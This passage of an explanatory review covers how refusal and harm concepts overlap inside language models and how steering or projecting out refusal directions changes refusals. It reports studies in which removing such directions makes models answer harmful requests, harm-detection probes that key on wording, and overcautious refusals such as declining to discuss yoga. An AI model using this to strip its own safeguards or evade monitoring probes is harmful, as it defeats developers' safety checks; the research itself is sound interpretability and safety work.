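Training can arrange features according to which ones appear together. Elhage and colleagues also tested features that always appeared together. When there was room, the networks made them perpendicular, so that neither distorted the reading of the other. With less room, the networks placed them side by side. With even less room, the networks merged two features a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference between them. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions.

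In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million passages and trained a similar network to compress and reconstruct those records. Words that often appeared together had overlapping directions, and the overlap was useful. For example, the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which was usually correct. The directions for the months formed a circle, much like the one Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2.

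A network might learn overlapping representations because they can require smaller weights. Suppose two features always appear together. Storing them separately takes two perpendicular arrows of length 1, with a total squared length of 2. If both arrows point in the same direction instead, each can have a length of about 0.71, for a total squared length of 1. When both features are present, each gets 0.5 of its reading from itself and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. This is just as accurate as storing them separately, unless only one feature is present, in which case both incorrectly read 0.5.

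Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours grouping related concepts together because that arrangement needs smaller weights. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, groups of related words, such as verbs, names and sports terms, were distinct when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker when it had 800. They reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

Packing and shared meaning are hard to separate in these results, because the overlap follows the relationships between words but also depends partly on a shortage of space. In a simpler test with 12 related features, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 it made them all perpendicular. Some of the overlap between related concepts in a language model might therefore shrink if the model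 had more dimensions. The relationships are also only statistical, so a model could place fireworks near explosives because the same texts mention both, whether or not they pose the same danger.

### Overlap that more space would not remove

Some concepts would overlap even if the model had unlimited dimensions, because they share components. Suppose a model represents explosives as 0.8 times a "can injure people" component plus 0.6 times a component specific to explosives, and poisons as 0.8 times the same shared component plus 0.6 times one specific to poisons. If the three components are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine similarity of the two concepts is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. That is about 41 times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and adding dimensions wouldn't reduce the similarity.

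A good dictionary of features could list the three components separately. A researcher could then adjust only the component specific to explosives, which would change the reading for explosives but not the one for poisons. This may not change whether the model refuses, though. If the model refuses questions about explosives because explosives can injure people, the developer has to change how it responds to the shared component for causing injury, which will also affect questions about poisons.

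With a shared output, two concepts can be perpendicular and still affect each other's refusals. Imagine a model that refuses whenever

explosives reading + privacy reading − 0.5

is positive. A developer wants it to answer questions about explosives, which have readings of 1 and 0. Reducing the weight on the explosives reading from 1 to 0.3 lowers the total from 0.5 to −0.2, so the model answers. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.2 also lowers the total to −0.2, but the model now answers privacy requests that it used to refuse. A test that contained only questions about explosives could not distinguish the two changes.

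A single neuron in a real model can respond to unrelated subjects and promote the same output for each. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely both when the context concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Changing this neuron can affect both subjects even if their representations are not similar. This example does not show that refusals work the same way.

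### What could a better dictionary remove?

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders mainly to deal with packing, by giving overlapping features separate dictionary entries. A better dictionary would stop researchers from mistaking a mixture of unrelated features for one concept, and might let them choose a steering direction less mixed with other features. The model itself would not change, and would still represent all those features in the same limited number of dimensions.

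For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. They rewrote it in terms of tokens, positions and 4,096 learned features, and calculated the direct effect of each on the others and on the model's output. This increased the number of weights from 2.9 million to about 331 million, because every pair of connected parts now had its own weight.

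One of these weights linked the token "IN" to the token "utions". It was the largest direct weight from "IN" to any possible next token, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. Whenever the weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse. The researchers concluded that it was a by-product of compressing so many connections into the residual stream. It usually did little harm because other parts of the model strongly favoured different tokens.

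Removing the least effective 70% of the connections increased the model's average prediction error by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by 0.1. But the most harmful weights were mixed in with helpful ones, and a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it helped. So even with a good dictionary, a researcher would have to measure which connections have real effects. The dictionary can separate features that packing has mixed together and identify a component that two concepts share, but it can't make the model stop using that component or prevent several causes from leading to the same refusal.

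### Are neurons already clean?

The case for superposition relied partly on polysemantic neurons, which are single units inside a multilayer perceptron that respond to several apparently unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped produce some of it.

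The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as a way to store the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Changing the network's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, also made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. The neurons in smaller versions that Cammarata trained covered broader categories, such as all cars, and did not combine unrelated ones.

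Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's range grows by small, reasonable steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90% of these outputs had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how many weak responses one counts and on what qualifies as one function. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds more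 weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the perceptrons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' outputs to zero for each token increased the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

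Earlier studies had mostly looked at which texts activate a neuron, but Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which applies the method to safety problems, they explain that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector. To interpret these vectors, they used the J-lens, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The technique comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

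This is evidence against the idea that neurons usually write arbitrary mixtures of concepts, but it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of text. The "John" neuron, for example, counts as clean because it contributes a single concept, but it responds to two unrelated kinds of text. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

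Other researchers have also found neurons more useful than expected. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do. A sparse description may still involve many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

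The same reply questions how far the results from mixture-of-experts models extend. In two other models of this type, neurons looked selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before sending them to different experts. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked for this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and has only announced a study of Cammarata's 90% estimate. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's findings to apply to unpublished commercial models, but notes that nobody outside the companies can check.

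### Why clean neurons would not end overlap

Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, concepts could still overlap in the residual stream, where researchers usually look for refusal directions. The largest Gemma 3 model has a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, so the 286,000 neurons it needs for one token outnumber the dimensions by about 53 to 1. The vectors those neurons add to the stream therefore can't all be perpendicular. The ratio doesn't measure how many separate concepts the model stores, because many neurons may add closely related vectors.

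In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the residual stream needs it far more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, the recent findings about neurons and the earlier argument about packing can both be largely correct.

Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of packing. For example, two neurons can represent two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this kind of rotation as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

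Even when each neuron has one clear function, concepts can overlap for other reasons. A neuron that detects danger to people should respond to both explosives and poisons, so weakening it to change refusals about one would probably weaken refusals about the other. Cammarata's smaller image networks had a similar limitation, because a neuron that responds to every kind of car can't be used to change the network's response to only one kind. In the larger networks, separate neurons for particular cars would allow a more specific change.

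A neuron whose only effect is to make an apology more likely would be easy to understand. If requests about weapons, privacy and malicious software all activated it, switching it off could weaken all three refusals without changing the model's knowledge of the subjects. To find out whether this had happened, a researcher would have to check the model's internal representations of the three subjects as well as its replies.

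## How is entanglement found and measured?

Researchers look for entanglement by comparing a model's representations of two concepts, or by changing one behaviour and recording what happens to others. Comparing representations takes much less work, but it only shows that two concepts have something in common inside the model, and changing one may still not affect the other.

### The angle between two directions

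The quickest check is the cosine similarity of two concept directions. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is far too large to be chance. It may still come from how the researcher calculated the directions.

Suppose the average activations for requests about violence, requests about privacy and harmless requests are the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the other two gives the directions (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. This overlap comes entirely from subtracting the same harmless average from both. Cosines should therefore be large when a study compares many kinds of harmful request with one set of harmless ones, even if the model represents each kind separately.

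Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026) used this kind of design in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*. They followed seven kinds of harmful request through 39 saved versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from before training to the finished assistant, and took all their harmless requests from one dataset. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed close together, and the direction for privacy violations was the furthest from the rest. Some of this pattern appeared before training, when the model's weights were random and so it could not have represented what any request meant. The researchers suspect this is because related kinds of request share words and sentence structures.

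The pattern changed most in the first part of pretraining and then settled. The main later change came during supervised fine-tuning, when the directions for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the average direction for all harmful requests. This could be because learning to refuse added a shared component to every category, but the study did not test this explanation.

Cosine similarity compares single directions, so it can miss overlap between concepts that each need several directions. It is also the same whether concept A is compared with concept B or B with A, so it can't show that changing A affects B more than changing B affects A.

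### The overlap between two subspaces

Principal angles extend the comparison to subspaces. For two planes, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between an arrow in one and an arrow in the other. The second is the smallest angle between arrows perpendicular to the first pair. A common overlap score is the average of the squared cosines of these angles, which is 0 for perpendicular planes and 1 for identical ones.

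Let one plane contain the arrows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the other contain (0.87, 0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The first arrows in each plane are 30 degrees apart, and the second arrows are 90 degrees apart. The overlap is

(cos² 30° + cos² 90°) / 2 = (0.75 + 0) / 2 = 0.375

Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions have an average overlap of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, so 0.375 is more than 700 times the chance level. A researcher who represented each concept by only the second arrow in its plane would have found a cosine of zero and missed the overlap.

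The average doesn't show how the overlap is distributed. Two planes with both principal angles at about 52 degrees also score 0.375, although their closest directions are further apart than those of the pair at 30 degrees. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) uses the smallest principal angle instead, because it determines the worst interference. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.43 for the pair at 30 degrees. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless each paper reports its own chance level. *Arithmetic in the Wild* does so by measuring 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces, the same size as those it studies. The size matters because larger subspaces overlap more by chance. With the squared formula, 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would average 0.004, eight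 times the figure for planes.

A high score can also mean that a subspace contains more than its concept. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, set out four requirements for a good concept subspace:

- Removing it leaves no information about the concept.
- It contains all the information about the concept.
- Removing it leaves other information intact.
- It contains nothing else.

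Correlations in text make these hard to satisfy together. In one of their examples, a tiny language uses "walk" only in the plural and "goes" only in the singular. Knowing the verb is then enough to know whether it is singular or plural, so removing every clue to number also removes the verb's identity. Guerner and colleagues break this correlation by combining the part of one activation that lies inside the subspace with the part of another that lies outside it. Under this test, a single direction captured much of the information about singular and plural verbs in English, and the researchers could use it to control which form a model wrote. The same control failed for grammatical gender in French. A similar correlation could affect refusals if all the requests for malicious software in a dataset mention code. A subspace fitted to those requests would overlap with one for ordinary programming,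 even if the model could distinguish the two kinds of request.

### Shared latents

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to list the latents that respond to each concept and count how many appear on both lists. Unlike an angle, a shared latent can suggest what the concepts have in common, such as "can injure people". But the count depends on the dictionary's size, because a larger dictionary may split one shared latent into two more specific ones.

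Finding no shared latents does not mean that two concepts are separate either. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* points out that concepts with entirely different latents can still occupy overlapping subspaces, because the latents' directions are not all perpendicular.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether latents that look separate can be changed separately. They generated sentences with known labels for tense, active or passive voice, sentiment and subject area, and used two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Most latents predicted only one concept, although it generally took about ten latents to predict a concept as well as possible. The researchers then steered with the latent that best matched each concept and used probes at the last layer to measure the effects on all the others. Their selectivity score is

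effect on the intended concept / total effect on all other concepts

ignoring the signs of the effects. If steering towards "science" changes the science reading by 2 and the readings for sentiment, tense and voice by a total of 4, the selectivity is 0.5. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders and models. The combined side effects were usually larger than the intended effect, even though the latents had looked specific when the researchers only observed them.

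One explanation is that recognising a concept and producing it may involve different latents. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no latents that did both. In their own experiments, Mueller's team found that steering with two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The latents did not interfere with each other, but each affected several concepts.

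### Changing one behaviour and measuring the rest

Researchers can measure side effects directly with a table of cross-effects. Each row is a behaviour they change, and each column is a behaviour they measure. The diagonal holds the intended effects, and the other cells hold the side effects. The table has separate cells for behaviour A's effect on behaviour B and for B's effect on A, so it can show when the two differ.

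In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues made such tables for 67 behaviours in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered towards each behaviour at several strengths that left the text coherent, and another model scored the replies for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 replies per model. Steering towards one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

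The effect of steering one behavior on another often differed from the reverse effect. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be more thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it mispredicts at least one effect in each of these pairs. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. Ong and colleagues found no reliable relation between a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusals, although some researchers treat a low cosine as evidence that a vector is safe.

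The researchers predicted side effects better when they used a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other. They estimated what the steering vector would become a few layers later, then took the dot product of that estimate and the probe. This is the spillover calculation from the French and cooking example. Among the largest predicted side effects, it gave the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

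These results describe the text that models wrote, but they depend on the model that scored it. A second model from another company ranked the replies similarly, but a human rater's rankings met the researchers' standard of agreement for only four of 15 behaviours, including detecting harmful intent.

### Five kinds of refusal in one table

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured subspace overlap and cross-effects for refusals. They studied six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main dataset had 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful acts, copyright, sexual content, deception, and other violations of a platform's policy. They repeated the analysis with eight categories from existing safety benchmarks, and with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even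 when they are wrong.

For each request, the researchers recorded activations at the last token twice, once with an instruction that favoured compliance and once with one that favoured refusal. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and fitted a plane to the differences in each category, using the directions along which those differences varied most.

The planes might overlap only because each contains the model's choice between refusing and complying. The researchers therefore pooled the categories, found the two directions that correlated most strongly with that choice, and projected out the subspace they span, which they called the decision subspace, before measuring overlap. In Llama 3 8B, the average overlap fell from 0.83 to 0.67. It rose slightly in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.25 to 0.27, and in Mistral 7B, from 0.30 to 0.33, so the decision subspace had not inflated the average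 in those two models. The overlap expected by chance was about 0.0005.

To measure cross-effects, Sharma and colleagues projected out one category's plane and recorded the change in a refusal margin for every category:

margin = ln P("refuse") − ln P("comply")

The two probabilities are those of fixed labels that the model had to write before its reply. A change of −6.71 divides the odds of "refuse" by about 820, while a change of −0.21 divides them by only 1.2. The results for Gemma 2 9B at one of its later layers were:

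| Plane removed | Harmful acts | Copyright | Deception | Sexual content | Other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Deception | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Sexual content | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Other policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

The rows differ far more than the columns. Removing the deception plane made "refuse" much less likely for every category, while removing the copyright plane made it more likely for all of them. Removing the "other policy" plane affected copyright requests more than the requests it came from. We would expect this if removing a plane mostly shifted a general tendency to choose "refuse".

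The averages over the last 12 layers were similar. In the three smaller models, the average effect on other categories was 91% to 96% as large as the effect on the category whose plane the researchers removed. Weaker interventions reduced both effects but were no more specific.

### Does overlap predict the size of a side effect?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap identifies pairs that can affect each other but poorly predicts how strongly they do. In the three smaller models, the correlation between overlap and the size of the cross-effect was 0.43, 0.16 and 0.21, so overlap accounted for about 18%, 3% and 5% of the variation. Among the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, while Mistral Small 24B showed a different pattern.

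The reason may be that overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't account for effects that depend on which plane is removed. In the table, deception and sexual content had an overlap of 0.69, the highest of any pair in Gemma 2 9B. Removing the deception plane changed the margin for sexual content by −7.55, but removing the sexual content plane changed the margin for deception by +1.03. The sycophancy results also differed by direction. Mathematics and science overlapped by 0.84, yet removing the mathematics plane changed the science margin by −3.15, while removing the science plane changed the mathematics margin by only +0.25.

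Low overlap did not rule out large side effects either. In the benchmark data, the planes for sexual content and hate speech overlapped by only 0.02 in Gemma 2 9B. Removing the sexual content plane changed the margin for hate speech by −3.87, nearly as much as the −4.23 change for sexual content. So overlap only roughly indicates which pairs can interact.

To explain the size and asymmetry of the effects, the researchers measured the angle between each category's plane and the decision subspace. They report that removing planes closer to the decision subspace often had larger effects on other categories, and that the strongest effects mainly occurred when the two categories also overlapped. The method makes a link between closeness and effect size likely, because removing a plane close to the decision subspace also removes part of the signal for refusing anything. The researchers took out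 the decision subspace before measuring overlap, but they did not take it out of the planes they removed from the running model.

The detailed results only partly support this explanation. In Gemma 2 9B, the "other policy" plane was fairly close to the decision subspace, at 49 degrees, and had large effects. But the deception plane, at 75 degrees, had effects almost as large, while the copyright plane, the closest at 37 degrees, had effects less than half that size. In Mistral 7B at the same depth, removing the deception plane, the closest at 35 degrees, changed margins by only about 0.5, while removing the sexual content plane, at 56 degrees, changed them by about 17. In several of the larger models, planes further from the decision subspace tended to have stronger effects, the opposite of the main finding. Closeness to the decision subspace may help explain side effects in some models,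 but a developer could not rely on it to predict them.

### Labels, replies and later training

The refusal margin measures a preference between two labels, and a large change in it may not alter what a user sees. If the margin falls from 10 to 3, the odds of "refuse" over "comply" fall from about 22,000 to 1 to about 20 to 1, but the model would still choose "refuse" about 95% of the time. Even when it chooses "comply", it might decline in the reply itself. The table for Gemma 2 9B therefore shows how changes in the margin spread between categories, but not how many answers would change. To count those, researchers have to read or score the replies, as Ong and colleagues did.

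A table of cross-effects can also miss links that appear only after a different intervention. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explained science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. After training on the documents about Ducky, the models showed neither habit. When the researchers then trained them on examples of the science style alone, the models also began to discourage friendships. Across three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of replies to questions designed to elicit it. It never appeared in models given the same training without the documents.

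When Hahm and colleagues taught one of the models a related habit that the documents had not mentioned, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the linked second habit appeared in at most 10% of replies. A developer could therefore test several kinds of training, find no side effects, and still miss one that another kind would cause.

### When a probe learns the wording

All of these measures begin with examples of each concept, and the examples may differ in ways unrelated to the concept. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on malicious requests from other datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

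The researchers then made malicious requests harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased these requests, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%. The probes had mostly learned how malicious requests in the datasets were phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe requests in *XSTest*, which contain alarming words.

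The Olmo 3 study shows that this problem can arise early. Pace and colleagues scored each direction by the chance that a random harmful request lies further along it than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores were already around 0.9 near the start of pretraining. When they rewrote the test requests with different vocabulary, early scores for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but those for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even in the untrained model. On Wang and colleagues' requests with matching grammar, the untrained model scored close to 0.5 and later versions improved, as one would expect if training taught the model about harm.

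Steering gave similar results. Directions from the earliest versions separated the two datasets well, but they either made the finished model incoherent or failed to control its refusals reliably. Directions from later in pretraining worked better. Even then, pushing activations towards "harmful" could make the model refuse nearly everything, while pushing them the other way reduced refusals only modestly, so the effect of one could not be predicted from the effect of the other.

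Two concepts can look entangled just because the requests used to find them share wording. If requests about weapons and requests about privacy both begin with "How can I", and the harmless examples are mostly instructions such as "Summarise this article", both directions will partly reflect the difference between questions and instructions. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) reports accurate probes for 55 kinds of harm, using ten harmful requests for each kind and harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. High accuracy alone can't show whether these probes detect 55 concepts or a difference in style between two datasets. Matching every harmful request with a harmless one of the same form, as *XSTest* does, removes much of this ambiguity.

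### Layers, tokens and controls

Measured entanglement can depend on the choice of layer. In Mistral 7B, the average effect of removing one category's plane on the other categories fell from 6.9 to 1.1 within four layers. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the "other policy" plane sharply lowered the refusal margin for those requests at one layer and raised it at the next. Sharma and colleagues report results for many layers, so readers can see such changes. Pace and colleagues chose the layer that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the finished model and used it for every earlier version, so they may have underestimated versions that represented harm at other layers.

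The choice of token matters for a similar reason. Categories that the model refuses tend to have similar activations at the last token of a request, just before the reply. An activation at the word "explosives" may reflect more of the subject and less of the coming reply.

Measurements of entanglement also depend on how the activations are cleaned up before the comparison. When Sharma and colleagues removed one decision direction from the activations of Llama 3 8B, the correlation between overlap and cross-effects was 0.54. With two directions removed it was 0.43, and with four it was 0.02. They chose two partly because this gave a strong correlation, which makes the reported relation look firmer than it is. The number of directions used to represent each category also mattered. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a single direction affected its own category 1.75 times as much as the others. With two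 directions per category the ratio was 1.13, and with three it was 0.82.

A measurement needs a control that could plausibly have produced the same result. Sharma and colleagues removed random planes as a control and found that removing the learned planes had effects 147 to 319 times larger. This is good evidence that the learned planes matter to the model's choice, but weak evidence that each belongs to its own category, because a random plane in thousands of dimensions will miss nearly everything the model uses.

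Fitting the same category twice gives a stricter comparison. Sharma and colleagues redrew their examples at random and refitted each plane. The average overlap between fits of the same category was 0.69 in Llama 3 8B, 0.40 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral 7B. The researchers call the planes highly reproducible because these values are hundreds of times the chance level. But at the same layer, the planes for different categories had average overlaps of 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31. In Mistral 7B, then, two fits of the same category were barely more alike than fits of different categories. With 100 requests per category, the method may not be precise enough to tell whether that model represents the five kinds of refusal separately.

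## Is refusal one direction or many?

Sharma and colleagues' results don't show how many separate refusal mechanisms a model has. Other researchers have looked for directions that control refusal and asked what each represents. Some found one and others found many, partly because they examined different stages between when the model reads a request and when it declines.

### One direction in 13 models

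The simplest answer came from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a direction in each that controlled refusal. Projecting it out made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

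Projecting out the direction had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

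The finding shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but it doesn't rule out others. The researchers described it as closer to an existence proof. They averaged over many kinds of harmful request, which would have largely hidden any difference between refusing violence and refusing fraud. They also acknowledged that the direction's meaning was unclear. It could represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

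A small example shows how several directions can pass the same tests. Suppose a model takes readings s₁ and s₂ along two perpendicular directions and refuses whenever

max(0, s₁ + s₂ − 1)

is above 0.5. A harmful request has readings of (1, 1), which give a total of 1, and a harmless one has readings of (0, 0), which give 0. Projecting out either direction lowers the harmful request's total to 0, so the model answers. Adding 2 along either direction raises the harmless request's total to 1, so the model refuses. A researcher who found one of these directions could reasonably call it the refusal direction and never notice the other. The direction (0.6, 0.8), which lies between them, passes both tests too. Projecting it out changes (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12), and adding 2 along it changes (0, 0) to (1.2, 1.6).

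### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole regions of this kind in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each region is a cone, which consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + λ₃b₃ + …

where the b's are perpendicular vectors and no λ is negative. In the small example, the cone is the quarter of the plane between the two directions. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although many directions in the higher-dimensional cones had weak effects. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did. The researchers suggest that this is because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

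They found these directions by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's replies to harmless requests. Projecting out these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less, on average, than projecting out the usual difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the usual direction and to 56.7 with the new one. So part of the side effect came from how researchers had estimated the direction, and was avoidable when changing refusal.

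### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Refusal directions can affect each other even when they are perpendicular, so the perpendicular vectors that define a cone may not control refusal separately. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. When they projected out either one, activations in later layers also extended less far along the other.

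This can happen because later layers compute new readings from earlier ones. Suppose an activation has readings of 2 and 1 along two perpendicular directions, and the next layer adds half of the first reading to the second. The second reading then becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If we project out the first direction before that layer, the second reading doesn't change immediately, but the layer then adds 0 to it, so it stays at 1 instead of rising to 2.

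The researchers therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(a, u) = cos(a without v, u)

cos(a, v) = cos(a without u, v)

where a is the normal activation and "a without v" is the activation when the researchers project out v throughout the model. Neither removal may change how closely the activation points along the other direction, even indirectly.

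Several directions came close to meeting this standard while still controlling refusal. Each new one had to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and all the earlier ones. Later directions had weaker effects, but still much stronger ones than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out several directions together weakened refusal more than projecting out one, which suggests that they act at least partly through separate mechanisms.

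Since these directions came from gradient descent, they may be as unnatural as Hewitt's. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that optimised text could also change how strongly one of the independent directions was expressed in the model's activations. But they acknowledge that training all the directions towards the same target replies may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also used a single pool of harmful requests, so the directions don't correspond to refusals on separate topics such as weapons or privacy.

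*Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, an online research update, reports two almost perpendicular directions that controlled refusal in small open models, one for each of two categories of harm. One direction seemed to combine recognising the category with choosing the words of a refusal, while the other seemed to concern mostly the words. The update cautions that the evidence doesn't yet show that the two have different causes.

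### Judging harm and declining to help

A direction that controls refusal might represent either the judgement that a request is harmful or the decision to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

They compared activations at two points. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then wrongly refused or complied. Just before the reply, after the markers that end the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. When the model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations therefore resembled those for other harmless requests at the first point and those for refused harmful requests at the second.

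The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from just before the reply. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish them.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", even though "No" meant the request was harmless. The refusal direction seems to have made the model produce negative words regardless of what they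 meant in context, so it may represent something shallower than a decision to decline.

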